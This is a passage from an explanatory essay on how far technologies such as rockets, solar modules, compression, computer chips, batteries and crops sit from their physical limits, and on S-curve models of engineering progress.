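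Reuse lowered what a launch costs SpaceX, but the company has not passed all of the saving on to customers. Its list price rose from $62 million in 2018 to $74 million in 2026. *SpaceX IPO* (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026) notes that the company's IPO filing leaves the cost structure unresolved. Live in the Future cites outside estimates of $15 million to $28 million for one more Falcon 9 launch. If they are right, the list price is roughly three to five times that cost. The launch business still lost money in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). Its expenses include developing Starship, a much larger rocket.

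SpaceX wants to reuse both stages of Starship and cut the cost of a launch to between $10 and $100 per kilogram. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, this target assumes a vehicle that costs about $90 million to build and flies 100 times. If it carries 100 tonnes each time, construction adds $9 per kilogram. That rises to $90 if the vehicle flies ten times and $900 if it flies once. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes satellite analyst Tim Farrar's estimate that a launch may cost as much as $1,000 per kilogram without full reuse. By June 2026 Starship had made 12 test flights but had not yet delivered a payload to orbit.

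A superhuman designer could raise the specific impulse of a hydrogen engine by at most 13 per cent, but might make launches many times cheaper by designing a rocket that survives 100 flights.

### Solar module prices

Solar modules also became far cheaper without becoming far more efficient:

| Date | Price per watt | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $106 | 2019 dollars |
| 2010 | About $2 | 2010 dollars |
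| 2019 | $0.38 | 2019 dollars |
| End of 2024 | $0.08 | 2025 dollars |
| End of 2025 | $0.09 | 2025 dollars |

The figures for 1976 and 2019 come from Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, and the last two from an industry roadmap, ITRPV (2026). The series cover slightly different markets, but even allowing for that, the price has fallen more than twentyfold since 2010. According to ITRPV, the price has dropped by 26 per cent with each doubling of the total quantity shipped since 1976.

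*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives the efficiency of commercial silicon modules as just under 25 per cent, up from about 17 per cent ten years earlier. That improvement alone would have reduced the price per watt by about a third.

Module prices recently fell further than the cost of making them. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers had too much capacity and often sold modules close to or even below cost. In Europe, prices rose by 5 to 14 per cent in early 2026.

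In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik calculated how much each of eight variables had contributed to the fall in modules' cost per watt. That cost is roughly the cost of making a square metre of module, divided by the watts it produces and by the share of output that is free of faults. The eight variables, listed in CleanTechnica's *Solar Power Research Study Investigates Rapidly Declining Costs* (2019), include efficiency, the price of silicon, the amount of silicon used, the area of each wafer and the size of the factory.

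Higher efficiency was the largest single reason solar modules became cheaper between 1980 and 2012, but according to Greentech Media it accounted for only 24 per cent of the fall in cost. Cheaper materials, larger wafers, bigger factories and fewer faulty modules also contributed. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) later looked for the inventions behind these changes. pv magazine reports that they identified 81 since 1970, most of them from outside the solar industry.

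Efficiency may matter more in future because modules are now cheap. The cost of building a large solar plant fell from $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 to $667 in 2025. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters make up only about 35 per cent of the cost on average. Most of the rest goes on frames, cables, labour and permits, and some of these costs depend on the area of the modules. Raising efficiency from 25 per cent to silicon's limit of 29.4 per cent would reduce the area needed for a given output by 15 per cent.

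### Data compression

A compression program uses a model to estimate how likely each possible next symbol is, and a coder to turn the symbols into bits, with fewer bits for likelier symbols. Coders are almost perfect, but nobody knows how much better models could get.

If symbols occur independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, no coder can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the entropy:

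H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose a file has 1,000 symbols, and under the model each has a 90 per cent chance of being A and a 10 per cent chance of being B. The entropy is 0.469 bits per symbol, or 469 bits for the file. Huffman coding, a method from 1952, uses a whole number of bits for each symbol. The minimum is one bit, so the file takes 1,000 bits.

Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole file as one number between 0 and 1. For the sequence AAB it works as follows:

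1. A gets the lowest 90 per cent of the range and B the rest. The first A narrows the range to 0–0.9.
2. The second A narrows it to 0–0.81.
3. B takes the top tenth of what is left, 0.729–0.81.
4. The coder sends enough binary digits to identify a number in that range. The five digits 11000 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.75 and 0.78125.

Likely symbols narrow the range only slightly, so each takes a fraction of a bit. *Information Capacity* (2025) gives the length of the code as −log₂ of the sequence's probability, rounded up, plus one bit. For a file of 900 As and 100 Bs, the code is 470 bits long, 0.2 per cent above the entropy, so a superhuman designer could save one bit.

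However, the 469-bit limit holds only for this model. If every tenth symbol is a B, a model that includes this rule can predict the whole file from a few dozen bits that state the rule and the file's length. The coder was already within 0.2 per cent of its limit, but a better model makes the compressed file less than a tenth of the size.

Language models are useful here because they predict the next piece of text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that when a language model supplies the probabilities, the quality of its predictions almost entirely determines the size of the compressed file. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, combined a small language model with several simpler predictors and tested the result on the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*:

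| Program | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| gzip | About 2.8 |
| bzip2 | About 2.3 |
| CMIX | 1.63 |
| ts_zip, which uses a language model | 1.14 |
| Nacrith | 0.918 |

These are one developer's tests on one short book, which the language model may well have seen in training. The model's files take up about 500 megabytes, over 3,000 times as much as the book, and the receiver needs a copy. Compressing text this way makes sense only for someone who compresses a lot of it or already has the model. *Information Capacity* notes that larger models predict better but need more computation.

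Nacrith compresses text below the entropy that Tacconelli calculated for models in which each character depends on at most the two before it. This doesn't contradict Shannon, because Nacrith's language model uses far more of the preceding text. The real limit would be the entropy of English, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities. In 1951 Shannon used people's guesses of the next letter in a text to estimate this entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. For a single file, the limit is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can find that length for every file.

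### The trade-off front

When designs differ on several measures, there is often no single best one. A trade-off front is a set of designs in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. L3Harris's figures for the RL10 give an example:

| Version | Weight | Specific impulse | Thrust | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL10A-4-2 | 168 kg | 451.0 s | 99 kN | 2.29 m |
| RL10C-1-1 | 188 kg | 453.8 s | 106 kN | 2.46 m |
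| RL10C-1 | 191 kg | 449.7 s | 102 kN | 2.18 m |
| RL10C-3 | 230 kg | 460.1 s | 108 kN | 3.16 m |
| RL10C-X | 231 kg | 460.9 s | 107 kN | 3.31 m |
| RL10B-2 | 301 kg | 465.5 s | 110 kN | 4.15 m |

The RL10C-1 is heavier than the RL10C-1-1 and has less thrust and a lower specific impulse, so it is not on the Pareto front for those three measures. But it is the shortest of the six engines, which puts it on the front when length also counts, as it does for a rocket with little room between its stages.

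A longer nozzle raises the specific impulse but adds weight. Suppose a rocket stage with the lightest engine starts at 30 tonnes and has 10 tonnes left when its propellant runs out. With the RL10B-2, which has a longer nozzle, it could reach the same speed and have about 350 kilograms more left. The engine weighs 133 kilograms more, so the payload can grow by about 215 kilograms. If the stage starts at 9 tonnes and ends at 3, the RL10B-2 saves only about 105 kilograms of propellant, which is less than its extra weight, so the lighter engine is the better choice.

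When a theoretical limit prevents further gains on one measure, a better designer can still improve others without making that one worse. An engine with the RL10B-2's specific impulse and the RL10A-4-2's lower weight would be a real advance, even though its specific impulse would be no closer to the limit.

### When one measure decides

Some buyers will pay far more for a small improvement in a single measure. Satellite builders accept III–V solar cells at a thousand times the price of silicon ones because every extra square metre of panel adds weight and has to fold up inside the rocket. Fraunhofer ISE's *Record Efficiencies for Tandem Photovoltaic Modules* describes a III–V module with an efficiency of 34.2 per cent and identifies uses for it on Earth where space is limited. A twentyfold fall in the price of silicon modules helps such buyers little, and the limit on efficiency restricts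 what a better designer can offer them.

Small gains also matter where only the winner is paid. In electronic trading, the first order to arrive gets the deal, so firms pay for radio links that already carry signals at almost the speed of light. A link that is 0.1% faster can take all the business from its rival. But even a superhuman designer can't make a link faster once it runs in a straight line at the speed of light.

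The measure that matters most can also change over time. If launches become much cheaper, a satellite builder can afford to send up larger and heavier solar panels, and the price of the cells will matter more than their efficiency.

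## Technologies still far from their physical limits

Many of the technologies described so far come within a factor of two of a limit on at least one measure. They don't show how much of technology is near its limits, because we can measure the distance only to limits that someone has calculated. In computing, physicists know one limit exactly, and today's chips use at least tens of thousands of times the energy it requires.

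### The heat from erasing a bit

A bit can be in either of two states. To erase it, a machine sets it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. As in the derivation of the Carnot limit, they gain entropy Q/T when they receive heat Q at temperature T, so

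Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum average heat released by erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvins it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In 2012 physicists in Lyon tested the limit by storing one bit in the position of a tiny glass bead, which a laser could hold in either of two places. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to the limit.

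Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list what chips use in practice. CMOS is the technology behind almost all of today's processors. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules:

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | About 150 fJ | 50 million |
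| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | About 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |

The simple estimate of 10,000 for the headroom per switch assumed that every gate switches on every clock cycle. Typically only about a tenth of them do, so each switch uses about ten times as much energy as estimated, and the headroom is closer to 100,000.

### What conventional chips could still gain

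A switch that used only the Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules would be useless, because heat would keep flipping it at random. The chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a switch that stores energy E. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. To limit the whole chip to one accidental flip a second, E has to be about 46 kT, or 67 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues use ranges of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches for each calculation with 4-bit numbers.

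Wires in a chip lose more energy than transistors do. Every time a wire changes from 0 to 1, the chip has to charge it, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Halving that would cut the loss to a quarter, but in studies of small circuits, transistors leak so much below about 0.2 volts that the total loss rises again. Shorter wires would also reduce the loss, but they depend on smaller transistors.

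Ho and colleagues drew random values from the plausible range for each of these quantities and calculated the result many times. Their central estimate is that a conventional chip could do at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so the estimated limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹², so its efficiency could improve about 200-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the possible gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. They cite a doubling of AI chip efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

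This limit rests on assumptions that a designer can change. It does not cover chips that send data as light, chips that compute inside the memory, carbon nanotubes, or circuits that recover the energy stored in their wires.

### An estimate of how far computing could go

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, compare chips with the Landauer limit itself. They work at Forethought, a research organisation, and their calculation takes three steps:

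1. One joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. A calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps makes about 10.
3. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10¹³, so the headroom is about 3 million, or six and a half orders of magnitude.

For conventional chips, they adopt the factor of 200 from Ho and colleagues, which is also reasonable for 2025. Starting from 10¹³ calculations per joule, the central estimate leaves room for a 470-fold improvement if those calculations use 4-bit numbers and about a 120-fold improvement if they use 8-bit numbers.

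The second step optimistically assumes that each multiplication erases only 10 bits. An ordinary multiplier erases far more, because most of its gates discard information. Even getting down to 10 would require circuits that keep most of their intermediate results.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much AI could gain from better software and from more chips. They measure everything in effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how well the software uses it:

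| Source of growth | Possible factor |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | About 10⁶ |
| More chips, with solar power collected on Earth | About 10⁵ |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | A further 10⁹ |

The software figure is the largest apart from the combined solar ones, but it rests on the weakest evidence and isn't derived from any law of physics. The estimate puts the computing in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ calculations and assumes that training a future AI model, referred to as GPT-6, will take 10²⁹. That suggests at least five orders of magnitude of possible improvement. The estimate then adds between 4 and 12 more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution works without foresight, and uses the middle of the range.

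Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They set aside human constraints such as regulation, and warn progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, loses information because it outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three input combinations.

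A reversible gate's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

A long calculation with reversible gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce the heat that the gates avoided. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that the computer can instead copy out the answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra memory.

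The circuits must also recover their energy. A conventional chip charges a wire abruptly, which wastes as much energy as the wire stores, and then wastes the stored energy when the wire discharges. Charging the wire gradually wastes less, because the loss is inversely proportional to the charging time, and a suitable circuit can return most of the stored energy to the supply. No known law sets a minimum loss for a reversible step if the time it takes is unlimited.

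Reversible computing is expensive because its circuits must run slowly to save energy. A circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed wastes about a tenth as much energy per calculation, but the owner needs ten times as many chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, buying nine more chips to run all ten slowly would cost $270,000 and save about $2,700. Reversible computing therefore needs chips that are much cheaper to make, as well as circuits that few people are working on.

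### Whether the brain is near its limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain, too, could be far more efficient. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again, and he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. By contrast, he says, ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100 per cent efficient.

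Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, calls this estimate badly mistaken. He holds that both brains and living cells are already close to the best that is practical. A set of rough figures shows how the two men could reach such different conclusions. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* judges the H100's computing power to be similar to the brain's, at about 30 times the power consumption. Combining this with the limits above gives:

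| | Calculations per joule, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Human brain | About 10¹⁴ |
| Best possible conventional chip | About 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per calculation | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On these figures, the brain is a few hundred thousand times below the Landauer limit, close to Yudkowsky's estimate, but only about ten times below the best conventional chip. The brain figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how many calculations a synapse performs.

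Cannell gives three reasons why a practical computer can't approach the Landauer limit. Reliable switches need up to about 50 times that energy, and wires use energy too. Synapses also work with continuous signals, which need many particles to be precise. A signal carried by N particles varies by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. He estimates that a synapse uses about 6,000 electronvolts to do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication.

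*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, answers each point. A machine can recover much of the energy that makes a switch reliable. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Computers also don't have to use continuous signals, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs to take no more than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

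In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation" and that reversible computers could eventually do better. The remaining disagreement is mostly about engineering. Cannell considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future and optical parts too bulky for the short connections on a chip. The reply points out that this forecast assumes future inventors will neither make one of these practical nor find a third method, an assumption that thermodynamics can't support.

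Two physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel noted that nerves burn far more energy than the limit requires for the simple signals they carry (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*). David Wolpert expected the machinery that sends one bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*). A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* makes a similar objection about synapses, which release about 10,000 molecules for each spike and then have to take them back. None of these doubts conflicts with Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers.

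According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, the brain's nerve fibres may already be about as thin as physics permits. The ion channels in a fibre's wall occasionally open at random, and in a much thinner fibre a single opening could set off a false signal.

On some tasks, such as copying DNA, cells come far closer to the Landauer limit than any chip does. A cell uses about 40 kT of chemical energy to add one letter to a copy of DNA. Choosing one of four letters amounts to two bits, for which the Landauer limit is 1.4 kT, so the cell uses roughly 30 times the minimum.

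Cannell's earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain is near the practical limits, an AI that matches it will already have made most of the possible improvements, so it can't improve itself many times over in a short period. His critics reply that an AI doesn't have to fit inside a skull. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that used 100 megawatts as efficiently would have the computing power of 5 million brains. Cannell answers that building more hardware takes time and money, which limits how fast such growth can happen but not its eventual size.

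### Whether AI chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for making models run on smaller hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that AI chips have almost no room left to improve. Smaller transistors make calculations more efficient but help much less with moving data, so faster arithmetic would only leave a chip waiting for its memory. Ho and colleagues' figures support the point about data movement, since reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes about as much energy as 530 calculations with 16-bit numbers.

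Dettmers dates the peak in performance per dollar to around 2018. Later chips improved through one-time changes, such as faster memory and numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a multiplication about 16-fold, but after that the number of bits can be halved only twice more. He expects the gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives him some support. The gains in Nvidia's chips have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, whereas ordinary processors in the late twentieth century became faster without either. But a chip that uses more energy can still do more calculations per joule, and Ho and colleagues cite 15 years of steady improvement on that measure.

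Software also leaves much of each chip idle. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises employee Dan Fu's reply to such pessimism. He estimates that training often uses only about 20 per cent of a chip's capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Full use would make training about five times as fast on the same chips. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it has an interest in optimism. Some of the idle capacity also comes from the slow memory that Dettmers describes.

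His argument is strongest as a forecast about chips built roughly as they are now. It doesn't rule out a design that puts memory and arithmetic in the same place, which would remove most of the data movement he regards as the obstacle.

### Batteries, materials, living things and chemical plants

Other technologies range from close to their limits to very far away. The figures below are approximate:

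| Technology | Limit | Best value | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia from natural gas, energy per tonne | 21 GJ | 27–28 GJ | 1.3 |
| Maize and similar crops, sunlight stored | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1.6 |
| Desalination, energy per cubic metre | 1.06 kWh | 1.8 kWh | 1.7 |
| Wheat and similar crops, sunlight stored | 4.6% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Battery cells, energy per kilogram | 2,600 Wh (lithium and sulphur) | 500 Wh | 5 |
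| Carbon fibre, strength | 130 GPa (graphene) | 8 GPa | 16 |
| Enzymes, speed when the starting molecule is scarce | 10⁸–10⁹ | 10⁵ (a typical enzyme) | 1,000–10,000 |

**Ammonia** is the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser. Making it from nitrogen and hydrogen releases energy, so nearly all the energy an ammonia plant needs goes into producing the hydrogen. The first plants, a century ago, used about 100 gigajoules per tonne. The best modern ones are within a third of the theoretical minimum, even though the process runs at over 400 °C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. A better designer could still gain on other measures. A catalyst that worked under mild conditions would make small, cheap plants possible, and getting hydrogen from water would avoid the carbon dioxide released by making it from fossil fuels.

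**Desalination** is also nearer its limit than its reputation for wasting energy suggests. In reverse osmosis, pumps press seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. They have to overcome the osmotic pressure, about 27 times atmospheric pressure, which takes 0.76 kilowatt-hours for the first cubic metre of fresh water drawn from a large volume. As water leaves, the rest becomes saltier and the pressure rises. If the plant extracts half the water, the average is

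0.76 × 2 ln 2 = 1.06 kilowatt-hours.

A reverse-osmosis desalination plant that uses a single pressure throughout needs at least about 1.5 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water, because that pressure must match the osmotic pressure of the saltiest water at the end of the process. Pilot systems have reached 1.8 kWh. Whole plants use 3 to 4 kWh because they also pump in the seawater and clean it before it reaches the membrane. A perfectly permeable membrane would save little of that energy, but one that didn't clog would make much of the cleaning unnecessary.

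**Crops** in ordinary fields store less than 1 per cent of the solar energy they receive. In 2008 the plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that wheat, rice and most other plants could store at most 4.6 per cent, and that maize and others that concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves could store at most 6 per cent. About half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths plants can't use, and they lose most of the rest in turning light into sugar and in their own respiration. The best fields have reached more than half of the calculated maximums.

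The limit for wheat allows for waste that a designer can reduce. The plant's main enzyme sometimes captures oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, which creates an unwanted product. In 2019 researchers gave tobacco plants a shorter chemical route for processing that product, and the plants grew about 40 per cent larger in field trials. A solar cell, which uses none of a plant's chemistry, captures several times as much of the energy in sunlight as any crop can.

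**Batteries** are close to their limit in efficiency but far from it in energy stored per kilogram. A lithium-ion cell gives back about 95 per cent of the energy put into it, but the usual design needs six carbon atoms to hold each lithium atom, so 72 grams of carbon carry only 7 grams of lithium. The common pairing of carbon with lithium cobalt oxide can store at most about 390 watt-hours per kilogram. In 2023 the manufacturer Amprius passed that with a cell that stores 500 watt-hours per kilogram and uses silicon instead of carbon.

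Other battery chemistries have much higher limits. When lithium reacts with sulphur, 46 grams of the two release two moles of electrons at about 2.2 volts, or nearly 2,600 watt-hours per kilogram. Lithium and oxygen could reach about 3,500. No complete cell will reach these figures, because its casing, electrolyte and current-carrying metal foils add weight. Lithium–sulphur cells also wear out quickly, because the sulphur dissolves and swells. A better designer would have many materials to choose from, and the obstacle is a chemical side reaction that no law of physics requires.

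**Strong materials** fail because of their flaws. The theoretical strength of a perfect crystal is roughly a tenth of its stiffness, or about 20 gigapascals for steel. Ordinary structural steel fails at about 0.5 gigapascals. The stress at the tip of a crack is about 1 + 2√(a/r) times the stress in the surrounding material, where a is the crack's depth and r is the radius of its tip. A crack one micrometre deep with a tip radius of one nanometre multiplies the stress about 64 times.

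Small samples have fewer flaws, which makes them stronger. In 2008, physicists measured a strength of 130 gigapascals in a tiny sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. The strongest commercial carbon fibre reaches about 8 gigapascals. Most users couldn't benefit from all of that extra strength, because they want a material that bends before it breaks, and the moving defects that let steel bend also weaken it.

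**Enzymes** speed up the chemical reactions in cells. When the starting molecule is scarce, an enzyme can't work faster than it meets those molecules, which limits it to 10⁸ to 10⁹ reactions per second for each mole per litre of the starting molecule. A few enzymes reach this limit. *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Arren Bar-Even and colleagues, 2011) compiled measurements for several thousand enzymes and found a median of about 10⁵. With the starting molecule at one millionth of a mole per litre, the median enzyme completes one reaction every ten seconds, while the limit is at least 100 per second.

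Despite billions of years of evolution, many enzymes may be only as fast as the cell needs them to be. Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in a cell's central chemistry are on average about 30 times faster than those that make its less essential products. This suggests that a designer with other aims could improve many of them. But some reactions are harder than others, so many enzymes may be unable to reach the limit set by how often they meet the molecules they act on.

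### The energy system as a whole

The argument that only small gains remain needs a weighted count of fields, and Cullen and Allwood came close to providing one for energy in 2010. They traced the world's energy from fuels to the engines, motors, burners and lamps that turn it into motion, heat and light. For each kind of device, they compared its energy use with the theoretical minimum for the same output. They then combined the results, weighting each kind of device by the energy that flows through it, and sorted the losses by physical cause.

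"Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices" (Cullen and Allwood, 2010) estimates that global energy conversion is only 11 per cent efficient. If every conversion device worked at its theoretical maximum efficiency, the world could do the same with almost 90 per cent less energy.

The result is so low partly because losses multiply along a chain. Suppose a power station turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, the grid delivers 93 per cent of that, and an average LED lamp produces 24 per cent of the maximum possible light. The overall efficiency is then 9 per cent. With the best gas-fired power station (64 per cent), a grid that delivers 95 per cent, and the best LED package (57 per cent), it rises to 35 per cent. In this example, existing machines could provide a fourfold gain, and perfect ones a further factor of just under three.

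Cullen and Allwood's figure describes average devices, so it includes both how far the best designs are from the theoretical limit and how far the devices in use are from the best designs. Their theoretical maximum also ignores cost and the time a perfect process would take.

Paoli and Cullen later estimated that the United Kingdom could save 25 per cent. Their estimate is much smaller mainly because they used first-law efficiency, and by that measure a gas boiler has almost no room for improvement.

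In 2011 Cullen, Allwood and Edward Borgstein studied how energy is lost after devices such as boilers and engines deliver it. A house loses the boiler's heat through its walls, and a car loses the motion from its engine to the air, the tyres and the brakes. They estimated that practical changes to buildings, vehicles and equipment could save 73 per cent of the world's energy without improving the boilers and engines.

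It is hard to say where the limit lies for services such as home heating and car travel. Keeping a house at 20 °C takes no energy if no heat escapes, and a round trip by car requires no net work in principle. A designer can keep improving the insulation or reducing the drag, with smaller savings each time, and the energy needed has no minimum above zero.

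## Why engineering progress slows near a limit

How much a superhuman designer could speed up a slow field depends on whether physics, money, testing time or a shortage of ideas is holding it back. Between 1985 and 2024, the record loss in solid glass fibre fell by only 9 per cent as fibre makers struggled with the way glass scatters light, and a better designer could have done very little about that. Progress in error-correcting codes also stalled in the years before 1993, but codes were still far from the Shannon limit and researchers were missing an idea, so a better designer could have helped a great deal.

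### The S-curve

Engineers often describe the progress of a technology as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near a limit. The usual formula is the logistic function,

P = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where P is the performance at time t, L the limit, k a measure of how fast the technology improves, and t₀ the time when it reaches half its limit.

In this formula, the ratio of the distance covered to the distance left grows by the same factor in every equal period. If the ratio doubles every five years, a technology at half its limit will reach 67 per cent of the limit after five years, then 80, 89 and 94 per cent after 10, 15 and 20 years. Near the limit, the distance left roughly halves in each period.

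If the total effort spent on the technology also doubles in each period, every doubling of effort roughly halves the distance to the limit. A design at 90 per cent of the limit goes to about 95 per cent, then 97.5 and 98.75. The step from 90 to 95 takes as much effort as all the work before it, and the step from 95 to 97.5 takes twice as much as the step from 90 to 95.

A designer who could multiply the total effort by about a thousand would get ten doublings:

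| Share of the limit now | Share after 1,024 times the effort | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.2% | 91 times |
| 10% | 99.1% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1.11 times |

The designer who starts at 90 per cent gains only 11 per cent in performance, but cuts the distance to the limit about a thousandfold. As with motors, the value of that reduction depends on whether users pay for the output or for the loss. The example assumes that progress requires only design effort, and no law of physics guarantees that each doubling keeps halving the distance.

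An S-curve is a poor way to discover an unknown limit. If two technologies both have a performance of 1 today, but one has a limit of 100 and the other a limit of 1,000, the formula puts them at 7.5 and 7.9 after three of the doubling periods described above. Ordinary measurement errors could hide that difference.

### Foster's curves and Christensen's disk drives

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made S-curves popular among managers with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against effort instead of time. He argued that each technology's performance levels off near a physical limit, and that a technology based on a different principle then starts a new curve, often at a lower level but with a higher limit. Established companies tend to keep spending on the old technology. DuPont, for example, kept improving the nylon cords used to strengthen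 tyres while its rival Celanese won most of the market with polyester.

Hollow-core fibre fits Foster's account well. In 2005 it lost several times as much light as solid glass, and by 2025 it lost less.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the idea on the history of disk drives in two articles in 1992. The first found that components, such as the head that reads and writes data, followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. IBM moved early from heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, to thin-film heads. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept working on ferrite and packed data much more densely than IBM had managed with it, so IBM had not been close to ferrite's physical limit.

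Christensen concluded that predicting a technology will mature can itself slow progress, because a company that expects no more progress stops funding it. He also found that companies that switched early to new components gained no advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

In the second article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen showed that new companies did have an advantage in architecture, the way the parts of a drive fit together. They introduced smaller drives, which at first held less data than the large ones, but makers of desktop and portable computers bought them because they needed something small. A plot of capacity alone would not show why these drives succeeded.

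### Long waits and sudden steps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They collected the performance history of 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. For each market they chose one main measure, such as dots per inch for printers, and compared each technology's path with a single S-curve.

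In the data, performance typically stayed the same for years and then rose sharply, rather than following a single S-curve. Some pairs of rival technologies crossed in performance several times and others never did, contrary to the pattern in which a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and stays above.

In later work, Sood and Tellis report that gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and took the lead again. It would have been wrong to infer a physical limit from the first 15 years.

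In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates when a technology will next improve and by how much. They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies, and it predicted better than the traditional ones. Moore's law did not hold for technologies in general.

Part of the step pattern may come from how people record progress. A record stands until someone breaks it, and printer makers raise resolution when they launch a new model, so even steady laboratory work can appear as a series of steps. This weakens the case against a smooth curve, but it doesn't explain waits as long as 20 years, which are the ones that lead people to think a technology has reached its limit.

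### The rising cost of steady progress

Progress can also become harder without slowing down, if the number of researchers keeps growing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures this using research productivity, which it defines as the yearly growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

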